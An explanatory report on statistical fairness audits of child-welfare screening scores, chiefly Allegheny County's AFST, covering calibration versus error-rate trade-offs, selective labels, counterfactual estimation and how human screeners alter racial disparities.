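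Calibration guarantees equal precision across groups when a score has only two possible values, but not when it has 20, because one group's flagged children may cluster just above the threshold while more of the other's score well above it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score with a precision of 73.1% in one group and 68.5% in the other.

The false positive rate is a proxy for needless investigations, and in the example it is more than three times as high in group A. Every flag without a later removal counts as a false positive, although an investigation that ends without a removal may still have helped the family.

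The false negative rate is the share of removed children whom the model failed to flag. It is much higher in group B, where the model misses 40 of 90 removed children. The margin of error runs from 34% to 55%, compared with 11% to 22% in group A, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But a county could cut its false negative rate to zero by flagging everyone, so the rate means little without the false positive rate. In the Latin American model that Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited, the threshold in use missed about one in four of the children who were later separated from their families.

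A group's flag rate measures how often its members face whatever a flag triggers, but a high rate could mean that the group is in more danger or that the model is unfair to it.

The AUC measures the whole ranking without needing a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to how often a flag is right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives the example of a model with an AUC of about 0.70. Its high-risk flags are right roughly 70% of the time if half of all people have the outcome, but only about 10% of the time if 3% do. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) adds that comparing AUCs can mislead when one model is better at some thresholds and worse at others.

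Calculating the AUC separately by race also compares each child only with children in the same group, while screeners handle referrals from all groups. In the example, counting ties as half, a removed child in group A has an 89% chance of scoring higher than a child in group B who stayed home, but a removed child in group B has only a 67% chance of scoring higher than a child in group A who stayed home. The ACLU audit of the AFST used both this cross-group measure and the ordinary one, and concluded that the tool performed significantly worse for Black people.

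These measures go by several names. In the list that Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis compiled for child welfare, equal flag rates are "statistical parity," equal precision is "predictive parity," equal false positive rates are "predictive equality," and equal false negative rates are "equal opportunity." Some labels have more than one meaning. In their list, "accuracy equity" refers to the share of correct predictions, but in the 2018 audit of the AFST it refers to equal AUCs.

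### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true. The groups reoffended at different rates in the data (51% for Black and 39% for White defendants), so if high-risk ratings were equally likely to be right for both, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable.

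Her proof needs only counting. Take N children with base rate p. The county removes pN of them, and the model flags a share (1 − FNR) of those, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes (1 − FNR)pN correct flags. If the precision is PPV (for "positive predictive value"), each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N children who were not removed gives the false positive rate:

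FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.833, or 20.8%, in group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.556, or 6.2%, in group B. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, only the term p/(1 − p) differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. (The three measures in the formula could also be equal if the model never flagged a child wrongly, even if it missed some.) Neither is realistic in child protection. An auditor can still equalize some of the measures. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that precision and false negative rates can both be equal across groups if false positive rates differ.

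The invented county could try to help group B by flagging enough additional children in group B to lower the false negative rate to group A's 16.7%. It would need to catch 25 more of the removed children. The unflagged children all have the same low score, and the county removes only 5% of them, so it would have to flag about 500 more. Precision in group B would fall from 50% to 12.5%, and the false positive rate would rise from 6.2% to 65%. Low-scoring families in group B could also object that low-scoring families in group A were left alone despite having the same risk.

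The county could instead make the score work less well for group A. If it ignored 100 of group A's 300 flags at random, the false negative rate would rise to 44.4%, matching group B's, and precision would stay at 50%. The false positive rate would still be more than twice group B's (13.9% against 6.2%), and 50 more children whom the county later removed would go unflagged. A real score with 20 levels gives a county better options, but the formula still applies at every threshold.

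### The 2018 audit of the AFST

As the AFST was being introduced in 2016, the county enlisted Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, to check whether it discriminated against particular groups, according to Nature. The resulting audit was not fully independent, because her co-authors included Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who had built the tool, but it did include results that were unflattering to the model.

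The team had 76,964 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each for one child in one referral. They could use only the 46,503 that the county had investigated, because they mostly couldn't know whether the other children would have been removed after an investigation. They trained models on 32,086 of these and tested them on the remaining 14,417. They tested the corrected copy of the AFST and several possible replacements, including a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

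The copy was poorly calibrated at both ends of the scale. The county had removed 50% of the Black children with the top score of 20, but only 30% of the White children with that score. A White child with a score of 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child with an 18. Removal rates also differed by race at scores of 1 to 5. The random forest had smaller differences at low scores but was still miscalibrated near the top.

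The model overstated White children's risk of removal relative to Black children's, the opposite of what many critics would expect. A county that corrected the scores to match removals would have raised Black children's scores or lowered White children's, which would have widened the gap in flag rates. Because the finding is only about the risk of removal, the correction would also have built any bias in removals into the scores.

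The team also calculated error rates by race, counting the riskiest 25% of children, those scoring 16 or more, as flagged. Overall, the copy flagged 54% of removed children and 20% of the others. The curves plotting the model's performance across all thresholds were similar for Black, White and mixed-race children, but error rates at this threshold differed considerably. The false positive rate was significantly higher for mixed-race children. Chouldechova and colleagues showed these differences in a graph without giving the numbers, and did not say which trade-offs between the measures would be worth making. Similar checks by sex and poverty status found no strong sign of bias.

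The county has since replaced this model, so the 50% and 30% figures no longer describe the AFST. For the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for non-Black children, and described the tool as "slightly better" at predicting outcomes for non-Black children. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.03, even though the two confidence intervals overlap a little. A confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published intervals, runs from about 0.006 to 0.053, which excludes zero.

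The second version's flags were right about as often as they were wrong. In the test data, 47.6% of the referrals that the high-risk protocol would have flagged led to a child's removal within two years, and these accounted for 53.7% of all referrals that did. (The accompanying text gives slightly different figures, 43% and 55%.)

The developers reported that flagged Black children were 3.10 times as likely to be removed as unflagged Black children, and that the ratio for non-Black children was 3.20. They took this as evidence that the model was not miscalibrated. But similar ratios don't show that a flag means the same risk for both groups. If removal rates were 50% for flagged and 16% for unflagged Black children, and 30% and 9.4% for non-Black children, the ratios would be 3.1 and 3.2, even though flagged Black children would face a much higher risk than flagged non-Black children. The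 report also notes that precision still differed slightly by race, which suggested that non-Black children's scores were too high compared with Black children's. The problem from 2018 therefore remained after the model changed, although the report does not give its size.

The developers also compared the scores with visits to a children's hospital. For non-Black children, the odds of an injury visit were 1.89 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. For Black children, they were only 1.41 times as high. A high score was a weaker signal of injury for Black children, as one would expect if their scores partly reflected unequal treatment by the agency. As a check, the developers also looked at cancer visits, since abuse does not cause cancer, and found no strong link with the scores overall. But among non-Black children, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as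 high after a high-risk referral (margin of error 1.16 to 2.43), so something other than maltreatment, such as how often families use the hospital, may also explain part of the injury result.

According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the third version is still the latest. They report that, within each of three broad bands of its scores, referrals involving Black children more often led to a removal within three months. This is an imperfect test of calibration, because the county also investigated more of these referrals and they tended to list more children. But if the third version also understates Black children's risk of removal relative to White children's, part of the 6-point gap in screening between referrals with the same score reflects a real difference in that risk. Their separate estimate of the unwarranted disparity doesn't rely on the score, so it avoids this problem.

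### Which measure should govern

Hotline screeners can make two serious errors: investigating a family unnecessarily (a false positive) or missing a child who will be maltreated (a false negative). *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the burden that an investigation places on a family, but calls the harm from a false negative "insurmountable" because a child may die. Allegheny County's stated aims for the AFST include missing fewer children who face future maltreatment and making fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely.

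One argument for calibration is based on the harm these errors do. Suppose missing a child does harm m, a needless investigation does harm c, and a child's risk is p. Investigating is better when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/(c + m). If m and c are the same for every family, the least harmful policy is to apply the same risk threshold to everyone. A single score cutoff does this only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. In the example, flagging only the high scores is the best policy if missing a child is between 1 and 19 times as bad as a needless investigation. If it is more than 19 times as bad, the county should investigate everyone.

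The argument depends on removal being a good stand-in for harm and on investigations preventing that harm. It also depends on a needless investigation being equally bad for every family, which is doubtful if, for example, some families have already been investigated several times.

Supporters of calibration also object that error rates depend on who else is in the group. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and the example helps to show why. Suppose teachers start reporting more minor concerns in group A, which adds 600 low-scoring children, 30 of whom the county removes. Group A's false positive rate falls from 20.8% to 11.6%, and its false negative rate rises from 16.7% to 28.6%, although neither the model nor the original 900 children's scores have changed. An auditor who looked only at the error rates might wrongly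 conclude that the county had become fairer to families in group A or worse at protecting their children.

The case for comparing error rates is that they describe what happens to people whom the county should treat alike. The model fails to flag 44% of the children in group B who are heading for removal, against 17% in group A, even though the score is calibrated. If the county investigated every flagged child, families in group A who would never face a removal would be almost 15 percentage points more likely to be investigated than such families in group B. Chouldechova's 2017 paper makes a similar argument about sentencing. When a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, the extra penalty that one group's non-reoffenders can expect is proportional to the gap in false positive rates.

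*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing the measure according to how the score is used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. Hotline screening resembles all three, because the AFST gives screeners a number to interpret, a flag leads to a second look, and that second look brings an investigator with considerable power into the family's home.

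The ACLU's auditors declined to choose a measure of fairness. They calculated AUCs and false positive rates because the county and its developers had used such measures, but said they did not intend the results to show whether the tool was fair. In their view, a model can satisfy these measures and still worsen the harms of an oppressive system.

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the two kinds of complaint with a thought experiment, the "oracle test," in which an oracle knows with certainty which children the county will remove. In their example, the oracle flags 20% of group A and 10% of group B, with no errors. Any remaining complaint would be one that better predictions could not fix, for instance that removal is the wrong outcome to predict or that the oracle gives no reasons. The test also shows what is wrong with requiring equal flag rates, because the county would have to ignore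 some correct warnings about group A or investigate some group B families when it knew it had no reason to do so.

Calibration is a sensible minimum for a score that staff read as a number, because an uncalibrated number would mislead them. But calibration doesn't determine how many needless investigations are acceptable for each child found, which a county can discuss more easily with counts than with percentages. Flagging the low scores in group B would mean 475 more wrong flags to find 25 more children, or 19 wrong flags for each child. Parents and caseworkers may disagree with developers about whether that is acceptable. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) shows one way to ask them, through interviews in which social workers and parents explored a model's predictions for invented families based on Allegheny's data.

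### Common errors in audits

Rates calculated from small groups are unreliable. If group B had 90 children instead of 900, and the model missed 4 of the 9 who were removed, the false negative rate would still be 44.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 12% to 77%. Such an audit could easily miss a large disparity or report one that did not exist, so a finding of "no significant difference" in a small group is weak evidence of fairness.

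An auditor who splits the data further and checks dozens of subgroups will probably find some disparities by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) develops methods for checking many subgroups at once while allowing for this. It applies them to every combination of race, sex and age group in the COMPAS data and traces the high false positive rate among Black defendants more specifically to younger ones, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

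Relying on a single threshold can also mislead. The 2018 audit reported error rates for children scoring 16 or more because the county planned to lower the cutoff for its mandatory screen-in alert. At the time, the alert began at 18, and the second version's high-risk protocol kept that number, so the published error rates are for a cutoff that neither version used. A disparity that appears at every plausible threshold is much stronger evidence. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found unequal error rates both at ProPublica's cutoff and at the higher one its critics preferred.

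Treating siblings as independent makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose the 90 removed children in group B came from 40 households, and the model either caught or missed all the siblings in each. The auditor would effectively have 40 observations, and the margin of error on the false negative rate would grow from about 10 points either way to 15. Counting the same child repeatedly has a similar effect. The 82,211 records behind the AFST's second version covered only 46,507 children. An auditor can account for both problems by resampling whole families, with all their referrals, instead of individual records.

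*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), by Carnegie Mellon researchers who studied racial disparities in AFST decisions, reports that county staff contacted them in April 2022 about errors in the ID numbers they had used. These errors could confuse one child with several. The county then sent a new dataset with a corrected ID and a clearer marker for families that already had an open case.

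Measures with the same name can have different denominators. Rittenhouse and colleagues report "false positive" and "false negative" rates for screening decisions, but these appear to be shares of all referrals. The conventional false positive rate for child protective services referrals would be 100%, because the county must investigate all of them, yet they report 94% for White children before the AFST. The choice of denominator can greatly change a comparison. As a share of all children in the example, false negatives are 3.3% of group A and 4.4% of group B, a gap of about 1 point instead of 28.

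Definitions of race vary just as much. The 2018 audit used each child's recorded race and kept separate categories for mixed-race children and those whose race was unknown. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared Black children with all others. Rittenhouse and colleagues classified families by the race of the children on a referral, while the ACLU used the race of everyone listed. A family with a White mother, a Black father and a child recorded as White would count as White under the first rule and Black under the second. Results from these studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when they concern the same tool.

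The records may also be wrong, since a worker may enter a child's race from a caller's description or an old file without asking the family. Random mistakes tend to make disparities look smaller. If workers recorded a random 10% of each group in the example as belonging to the other, the measured gap in false positive rates would shrink from 14.7 points to 11.7. Mistakes that depend on the family's history could make disparities look larger or smaller. In the 2018 audit, the performance curve for children of unknown race differed most from the rest. If workers learn a child's race mainly by getting to know the family, dropping these children from an audit would remove many of those with the least contact with the agency.

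## Testing when the outcome is seen for only some children

The 2018 audit of the AFST could use only the records of children whom the county had investigated. This problem, in which past decisions determine which children's outcomes an auditor can observe, is called selective labels. It matters for comparisons by race because the county investigated Black and White children at different rates.

### Two kinds of missing outcome

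To check a prediction of removal, an auditor needs to know whether the county would have removed each child after an investigation, which is unknown for every child it screened out. Checking whether an agency treats equally endangered children alike requires knowing whether each child would have suffered maltreatment at home, and that is unknown for the children the agency removed.

Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals, one child per referral, screens in 450 and removes 45 of those children. Had it screened in the other 550 too, it might have removed none of them, for an overall removal rate of 4.5%, or all of them, for a rate of 59.5%. Without further assumptions, any rate in between is also consistent with the records.

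The gap is much smaller for maltreatment at home. Suppose that 130 of the 955 children who stayed at home in the same county later suffered maltreatment. If all 1,000 had stayed at home, the rate would have been between 13% (if none of the 45 removed children had suffered maltreatment) and 17.5% (if all of them had).

Screeners do not choose which children to investigate at random, so an auditor cannot assume that the investigated children are typical. Suppose that in each racial group, half of the children with a score of 10 are the subject of a call describing something alarming that the model does not use. If the county investigated every child, it would remove 20% of these children and 4% of the others, or 12% of each racial group, so the score is calibrated by race. But if screeners investigate every Black child and only the White children with alarming calls, the removal rate among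 investigated children will be 12% for Black children and 20% for White children. An auditor who looked only at these rates would wrongly conclude that the score understates the risk to White children. The 2018 audit found the opposite pattern, with higher removal rates for Black children at the top score. If Allegheny's screeners were selecting in this way, the true difference was larger than the audit found.

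### Estimating the unseen outcomes

One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from those of children with similar records. Suppose the 1,000 referrals differ only in whether someone had reported the family before.

| | Earlier referral | No earlier referral |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 400 | 600 |
| Screened in | 300 | 150 |
| Removed | 36 | 9 |
| Removal rate if screened in | 12% | 6% |

An auditor can apply the 12% rate to all 400 children in the first column and the 6% rate to all 600 in the second, which gives 48 + 36 = 84 removals, or 8.4%. Counting each investigated child in the first column as 400/300, or 1.33, children and each in the second as four gives the same answer.

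Real records contain hundreds of variables, so an auditor needs one statistical model to predict the outcome and another to predict the screening decision, and either could be wrong. A "doubly robust" estimate combines them:

estimated rate = average of [m(X) + (T/π(X)) × (Y − m(X))]

Here m(X) is the predicted chance of removal for a child with records X, T is 1 if the county screened the child in and 0 if not, π(X) is the chance of being screened in, and Y is 1 if the county removed the child. The second term corrects the predictions using the children whose outcomes are known, so only one of the two models, the outcome model or the screening model, has to be right. Suppose the outcome model is wrong and predicts 10% for everyone, or 100 removals. Among investigated children it predicts 30 removals in the first column, where there were 36, and 15 in the second, where there were 9. The corrections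 are +6 × 1.33 = +8 and −6 × 4 = −24, which bring the total back to 84. If instead the outcome model were right and the weights wrong, the prediction errors in each column would cancel out and the total would still be 84.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, applied this method to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny's hotline. They asked how likely another referral was within six months if the county did *not* investigate. They could observe this outcome for screened-out calls but had to estimate it for investigated ones, because the investigation might have changed what happened next. They could not have used removal as the outcome, because the county observes it only for families it investigates.

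Coston and colleagues compared a model trained on what happened after every call with a model trained only on screened-out calls. Judged against the recorded outcomes, the all-calls model looked better and the screened-out model looked poorly calibrated by race. But in the doubly robust evaluation, the screened-out model was well calibrated for both Black and White children, while the all-calls model underestimated the risk for both. The county had investigated Black families more often, and according to Coston and colleagues, its interventions had reduced those families' risk of another referral.

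Even a perfect model can therefore look biased. Suppose 20 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 White children would have another referral if nobody investigated, and a model flags exactly those children. The county investigates 15 of the flagged Black children and 5 of the flagged White children, and each investigation prevents the new referral. In the records, the false positive rate is then 16% for Black children (15 of 95) and 6% for White children (5 of 85). Adjusting the model to equalize these rates would make its predictions worse. Coston and colleagues found that methods for equalizing ordinary fairness measures can widen the gap between groups in measures that account for interventions.

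The evaluation is called "counterfactual" because it concerns what would have happened under a different decision. Some other definitions of fairness concern what would have happened if the child had been of a different race. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that this is the wrong basis for screening, because staff have to respond to the danger a child is actually in.

The method depends on three assumptions. Investigating one family must not change the outcome for another. Every kind of referral must have had some chance of receiving the decision under study. Allegheny always investigates allegations of abuse, so the method could not estimate what would happen if it ignored them. Finally, the records must include everything that influenced both the screening decision and the outcome.

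The last assumption is the most doubtful, and there is no way to test it with the data. Coston and colleagues thought it might be reasonable because their records included the allegations and the screeners' ratings of risk and danger. But a screener might also react to something that nobody records, such as a caller's hesitation. If, because of such details, screened-out children in the invented county were half as likely to need removal as investigated children with similar records, the true rate would be about 6.5% instead of 8.4%.

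As a further check, the researchers tested how well each model identified the children the county later removed. The model trained on all calls did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.48), while the model trained on screened-out calls reached 0.62. This supports the method only if workers generally removed the right children, which is one of the things a racial audit is meant to test.

### Comparing strict and lenient workers

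When cases go to workers at random, researchers don't need to rely on complete records, because strict and lenient workers see families who are similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded.

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in Michigan. The state's hotline sends each call to the screener who has been waiting longest, and local offices assign most investigations by rotation. The study covers 206,570 calls handled by 162 screeners between 2017 and 2019, and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators between 2008 and 2019. It excludes sexual abuse cases and repeat reports within a year, because offices do not assign these by chance. The results may not apply, then, to families with frequent recent reports, who are likely to have high scores in a model like the AFST.

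Their measure of unwarranted disparity compares children with the same potential for maltreatment. Let Y* be 1 if a child would suffer maltreatment within six months if left at home, and 0 otherwise. For removals, the gaps between Black and White children are:

Δ₁ = P(removed | Black, Y* = 1) − P(removed | White, Y* = 1)

Δ₀ = P(removed | Black, Y* = 0) − P(removed | White, Y* = 0)

The unwarranted disparity is μΔ₁ + (1 − μ)Δ₀, where μ is the share of all children for whom Y* is 1. The measure for screening replaces "removed" with "screened in." Both measures include indirect discrimination. If an agency treats poor families more harshly than other families whose children are equally safe, and Black families are more likely to be poor, the resulting racial difference counts as unwarranted even if no worker considers race.

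Y* is unknown for removed children. Suppose an agency receives referrals for 1,000 Black children and removes 30, and 140 of the 970 left at home later suffer maltreatment. If researchers knew that 15% of the 1,000 would have suffered maltreatment had they all stayed at home, they could infer that this group included 10 of the removed children (150 − 140). The agency would then have removed 10 of the 150 children who would have suffered maltreatment at home (6.7%) and 20 of the 850 who would not (2.4%). The researchers could calculate the same rates for White children and compare them. For each race, the only number they lack is the percentage of all referred children who would have suffered maltreatment had they all stayed at home.

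To estimate it, the researchers plot each screener's removal rate against the rate of later maltreatment among the children who stayed at home. They fit a line through these points and extend it to a removal rate of zero, where it gives the maltreatment rate expected if every child stayed at home. Many Michigan screeners have removal rates close to zero, so the line does not have to extend far. The approach would work less well for estimating the removal rate if every child were screened in, because Michigan screens in only 60% of calls and the line would have to extend to 100%.

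The estimates were:

| Decision | Average rate | Unwarranted disparity | Disparity relative to average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in a call | 60% | 5.0 points | 8% |
| Removal after an investigation | 3.4% | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Removal, among all calls | 2.0% | 1.1 points | 55% |

The estimated rate of later maltreatment was slightly lower for Black children (12.9%) than for White children (14.1%), so higher measured risk among Black children cannot explain the 55% difference in removals.

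Screeners accounted for 12.5% or 18.6% of the disparity in removals, depending on how the researchers divided it, and investigators accounted for the rest. The screeners' gap is larger in percentage points, but it contributes less to the disparity in removals because few investigations end in removal. If the same split held elsewhere, an agency that eliminated the unwarranted disparity at its hotline would still have more than four-fifths of the disparity in removals.

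The disparity was concentrated among children in danger. Of the children who would have suffered maltreatment at home, the agency removed 8.5% of those who were Black and 4.5% of those who were White. Among the other children, the gap was about half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Baron and colleagues suggest that the agency may be failing to protect White children, citing earlier Michigan research that found foster care improved children's safety and later outcomes. If they are right, an agency that closed the gap by removing fewer Black children could harm the children it left at home.

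The method assumes that investigators affect later maltreatment only by removing children. This would be false if some investigators arranged more effective help, or if their visits changed how parents behaved. When the researchers dropped the assumption, they still found an unwarranted disparity of 0.9 to 1.5 points among investigators. For the disparity to disappear, contact with investigators would have to lower the risk of maltreatment by about 5 points for Black children and raise it by about as much for White children.

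### Bounds where chance does not assign the cases

In Allegheny County, screeners do not appear to receive cases at random, so Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated bounds on the unwarranted disparity instead. As in the invented county, they considered every possibility for the missing outcomes, from none of the removed children being in danger to all of them, and reported the lowest and highest resulting disparity. Their estimate for screening before the AFST was 8.8 to 10.5 points, and the range was lower afterward.

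Bounds can be narrow when removals are rare. For Michigan's investigators, the bounds on the unwarranted disparity are 1.2 and 2.1 points. Both are above zero, so the finding of an overall disparity does not depend on extrapolation. Baron and colleagues also calculated bounds for other states, where the data do not identify individual workers. In the average state, investigators' unwarranted disparity was between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

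The bounds are much less informative about children in danger. Michigan's investigators removed 4.2% of the Black children they investigated and 3.0% of the White children. If every removed Black child was in danger and no removed White child was, the published averages imply that investigators removed 23% of endangered Black children and no endangered White children. In the opposite case, they removed no endangered Black children and 15% of endangered White children. The Black–White gap in removal rates among endangered children could therefore be anywhere from −15 to +23 percentage points.

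Extending the line gives a gap of 5.8 points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 10. The evidence that White children in danger receive too little protection is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a disparity exists. National data seem to support the conclusion about White children, with an average gap of 3.7 points among endangered children, but that figure comes from averaging each state's upper and lower bounds.

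### When future maltreatment is another agency record

Baron and colleagues could not observe maltreatment directly, so they counted a child as maltreated if the agency opened another investigation within six months. An investigation requires someone to call the hotline and a screener to screen the call in, and either may treat Black and White families differently.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 children in each group would suffer harm at home, and that the agency treats the groups identically, removing 20 of those 100 and nobody else. But if left at home, only half of the White children who would suffer harm would be investigated again, compared with all of the Black children who would. Another 100 Black children who are safe at home would also be investigated again.

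| | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Would face another investigation | 50 | 200 |
| Of these, removed | 10 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
| Would not | 950 | 800 |
| Of these, removed | 10 (1.1%) | 0 (0%) |

The formula gives an unwarranted disparity of −2.2 points, as if the agency were harsher on White children. Excessive reporting of Black families therefore makes the measure too low and could hide a real disparity completely. If callers and screeners were instead more likely to overlook danger to Black children, the measure would be too high.

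Several studies cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues give reason to suspect the first error. They find that physicians may be more likely to report possible abuse when a child is Black and to miss it when a child is White. If so, the true disparity in Michigan is larger than 55%.

The researchers found similar disparities when they repeated the analysis with shorter periods, substantiated allegations or later removals. The results were also similar for calls from people legally required to report, such as teachers and doctors, and for calls from relatives and neighbors. These checks make it less likely that one type of caller or one definition of maltreatment produced the result. They cannot rule out a bias that all callers share, because every version of the outcome begins with a report to the same agency.

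The measure also treats all maltreatment as equally serious, though one new investigation may follow a broken arm and another a dirty kitchen. If the Black children who would face another investigation were in worse danger on average than the White children who would, some of the gap in removals would be justified. If they were in less danger, because callers report Black families over smaller matters, the treatment was even more unequal than it appears from the figures.

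### Checking scores against hospital injuries

Hospital records offer an outcome that the agency does not decide, and they cover children whom the county screened out. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) linked Allegheny's referrals to records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Among children with the highest 5% of scores, 14.5% had a hospital visit for an injury, compared with 4.9% of those in the lower half. The AFST's scores therefore predict injuries as well as the agency's own behavior.

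In the developers' report on the second version, the racial difference in injury visits after high-risk referrals also appeared in visits for abuse injuries and suicide. The table shows the odds of each type of visit after a high-risk referral, relative to the odds after other referrals. Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated these ratios from all 82,211 records, including those of screened-out children.

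| Type of visit | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (as a check) | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The weaker link for Black children fits the view that their scores partly reflect unequal treatment by the agency. But the research center's summary of the 2020 study describes the AFST as particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children and concludes that the system may be failing to protect them.

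The odds ratios cannot settle this, because each one compares children of the same race. Suppose 8% of unflagged children in both groups have an injury visit. The ratios then imply a rate of 11% for flagged Black children and 14% for flagged non-Black children, so a flag overstates the danger to Black children relative to non-Black children. But if the rate for unflagged Black children is 15% and the non-Black rates stay the same, the rate for flagged Black children is 20%, and the flag understates the danger to them. An auditor would need the injury rates for each race at each score.

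The cancer figures make the comparison even less certain, because differences in how readily families use the hospital could affect both injury and cancer visits. A crude correction is to divide each group's injury ratio by its cancer ratio, which gives 1.57 for Black children and 1.13 for non-Black children and reverses the order. This correction is unreliable because cancer is rare and the ratios have wide margins of error, but the conclusion that the score detects danger better among White children is also unreliable.

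Removal can also distort the results, because a child in foster care is no longer exposed to danger at home. If the county removed flagged Black children more often than flagged non-Black children, it may have prevented more injuries among the Black children, and the score would then look less accurate for them. Hospital records reflect the county's past decisions, so an auditor still has to estimate what would have happened without those decisions.

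The figures for injuries from abuse also depend on doctors' suspicions. MDedge's *Clinicians More Likely to Flag Black Kids’ Injuries as Abuse* describes a study of US hospital admissions for traumatic injury between 2006 and 2016, representing 634,309 children. HealthDay's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* reports that the odds of a code for suspected abuse were 10% higher for Black patients after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic factors and hospital characteristics. A model could therefore appear to predict abuse among Black children partly because doctors were quicker to suspect it.

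Checks of other models have also linked scores to physical harm. In a study summarized by the American Academy of Pediatrics, researchers used birth records to predict which children would have a substantiated allegation of maltreatment. Half of the children who died from injuries in their first three years had scores in the top 10%. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports no relationship in San Diego County between risk level and hospital visits unrelated to maltreatment, a clearer result than Allegheny's for non-Black children. These findings are good evidence that the models detect real danger, but such models can still overstate the danger to one racial group.

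## What changes when workers can overrule the score

A score that overstates the danger to Black children affects them only if staff act on it. Hotline screeners may follow a score, ignore it or overrule it, so the racial gap in their decisions can be narrower or wider than the gap in the scores.

For a score with one threshold, the share of a group that staff investigate is

f × a + (1 − f) × b

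where f is the flag rate, a is the share of flagged children whom staff investigate, and b is the share of unflagged children whom they investigate. Suppose a model flags 40% of Black children and 20% of White children. If staff investigate every flagged child and nobody else, the gap in investigations is 20 points, the same as the gap in flags. If they investigate 70% of flagged children and 30% of the others, whatever their race, the rates are 46% and 38%, and the gap falls to 8 points. If they tossed a coin for every child, there would be no gap at all. A smaller gap than the score alone would produce is therefore no proof of good judgment.

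Staff can also respond to the same flag differently depending on race. If they investigated 95% of flagged Black children, 50% of flagged White children and 30% of everyone else, the racial gap in investigation rates would be 22 points, wider than if they had followed the score exactly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes a similar pattern in Kentucky bail decisions, where research found that judges overrode low and moderate risk predictions more often for Black defendants than for White ones.

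An auditor can measure how much staff change the outcome by comparing their decisions with a simulated rule that uses only the score. The rule screens in the highest-scoring referrals, up to the number that staff screened in. The numbers need to match because the racial gap in screen-in rates depends on how many referrals are screened in. For example, a rule that screened in every referral would have no gap.

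### Screening by score alone in Allegheny County

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, made this comparison for the first version of the AFST. They used 51,750 records from August 2016 to May 2018 and 31,025 from the 19 months before the launch, each for one child in one referral. They left out referrals that the county had to investigate and referrals about families with open cases, because the score could not have affected either group.

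The simulated rule screened in every referral with a score of 15 or more, the point at which the screener's display changed to "High risk." It would have screened in 62% of Black and White children combined, close to the 58% that staff screened in. But the rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of White children, a gap of 20 points, while staff screened in 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. The rule's gap was also larger than the staff's at every other cutoff from 10 to 20.

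The researchers repeated the analysis with the county's corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. The main result held:

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Simulated rule, score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

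The Associated Press's figures for the score alone, from a separate paper co-written by Chouldechova, were almost the same.

In the corrected data, however, the rule would have screened in 59% of the Black and White children, while staff screened in 47%. A fairer comparison needs a stricter cutoff that matches the staff's rate. The mandatory screen-in alert covered 27% of these children and had a racial gap of 11.7 points, so a rule that screened in 47% would probably have had a gap of roughly 15 points, still about twice the gap in the staff's decisions.

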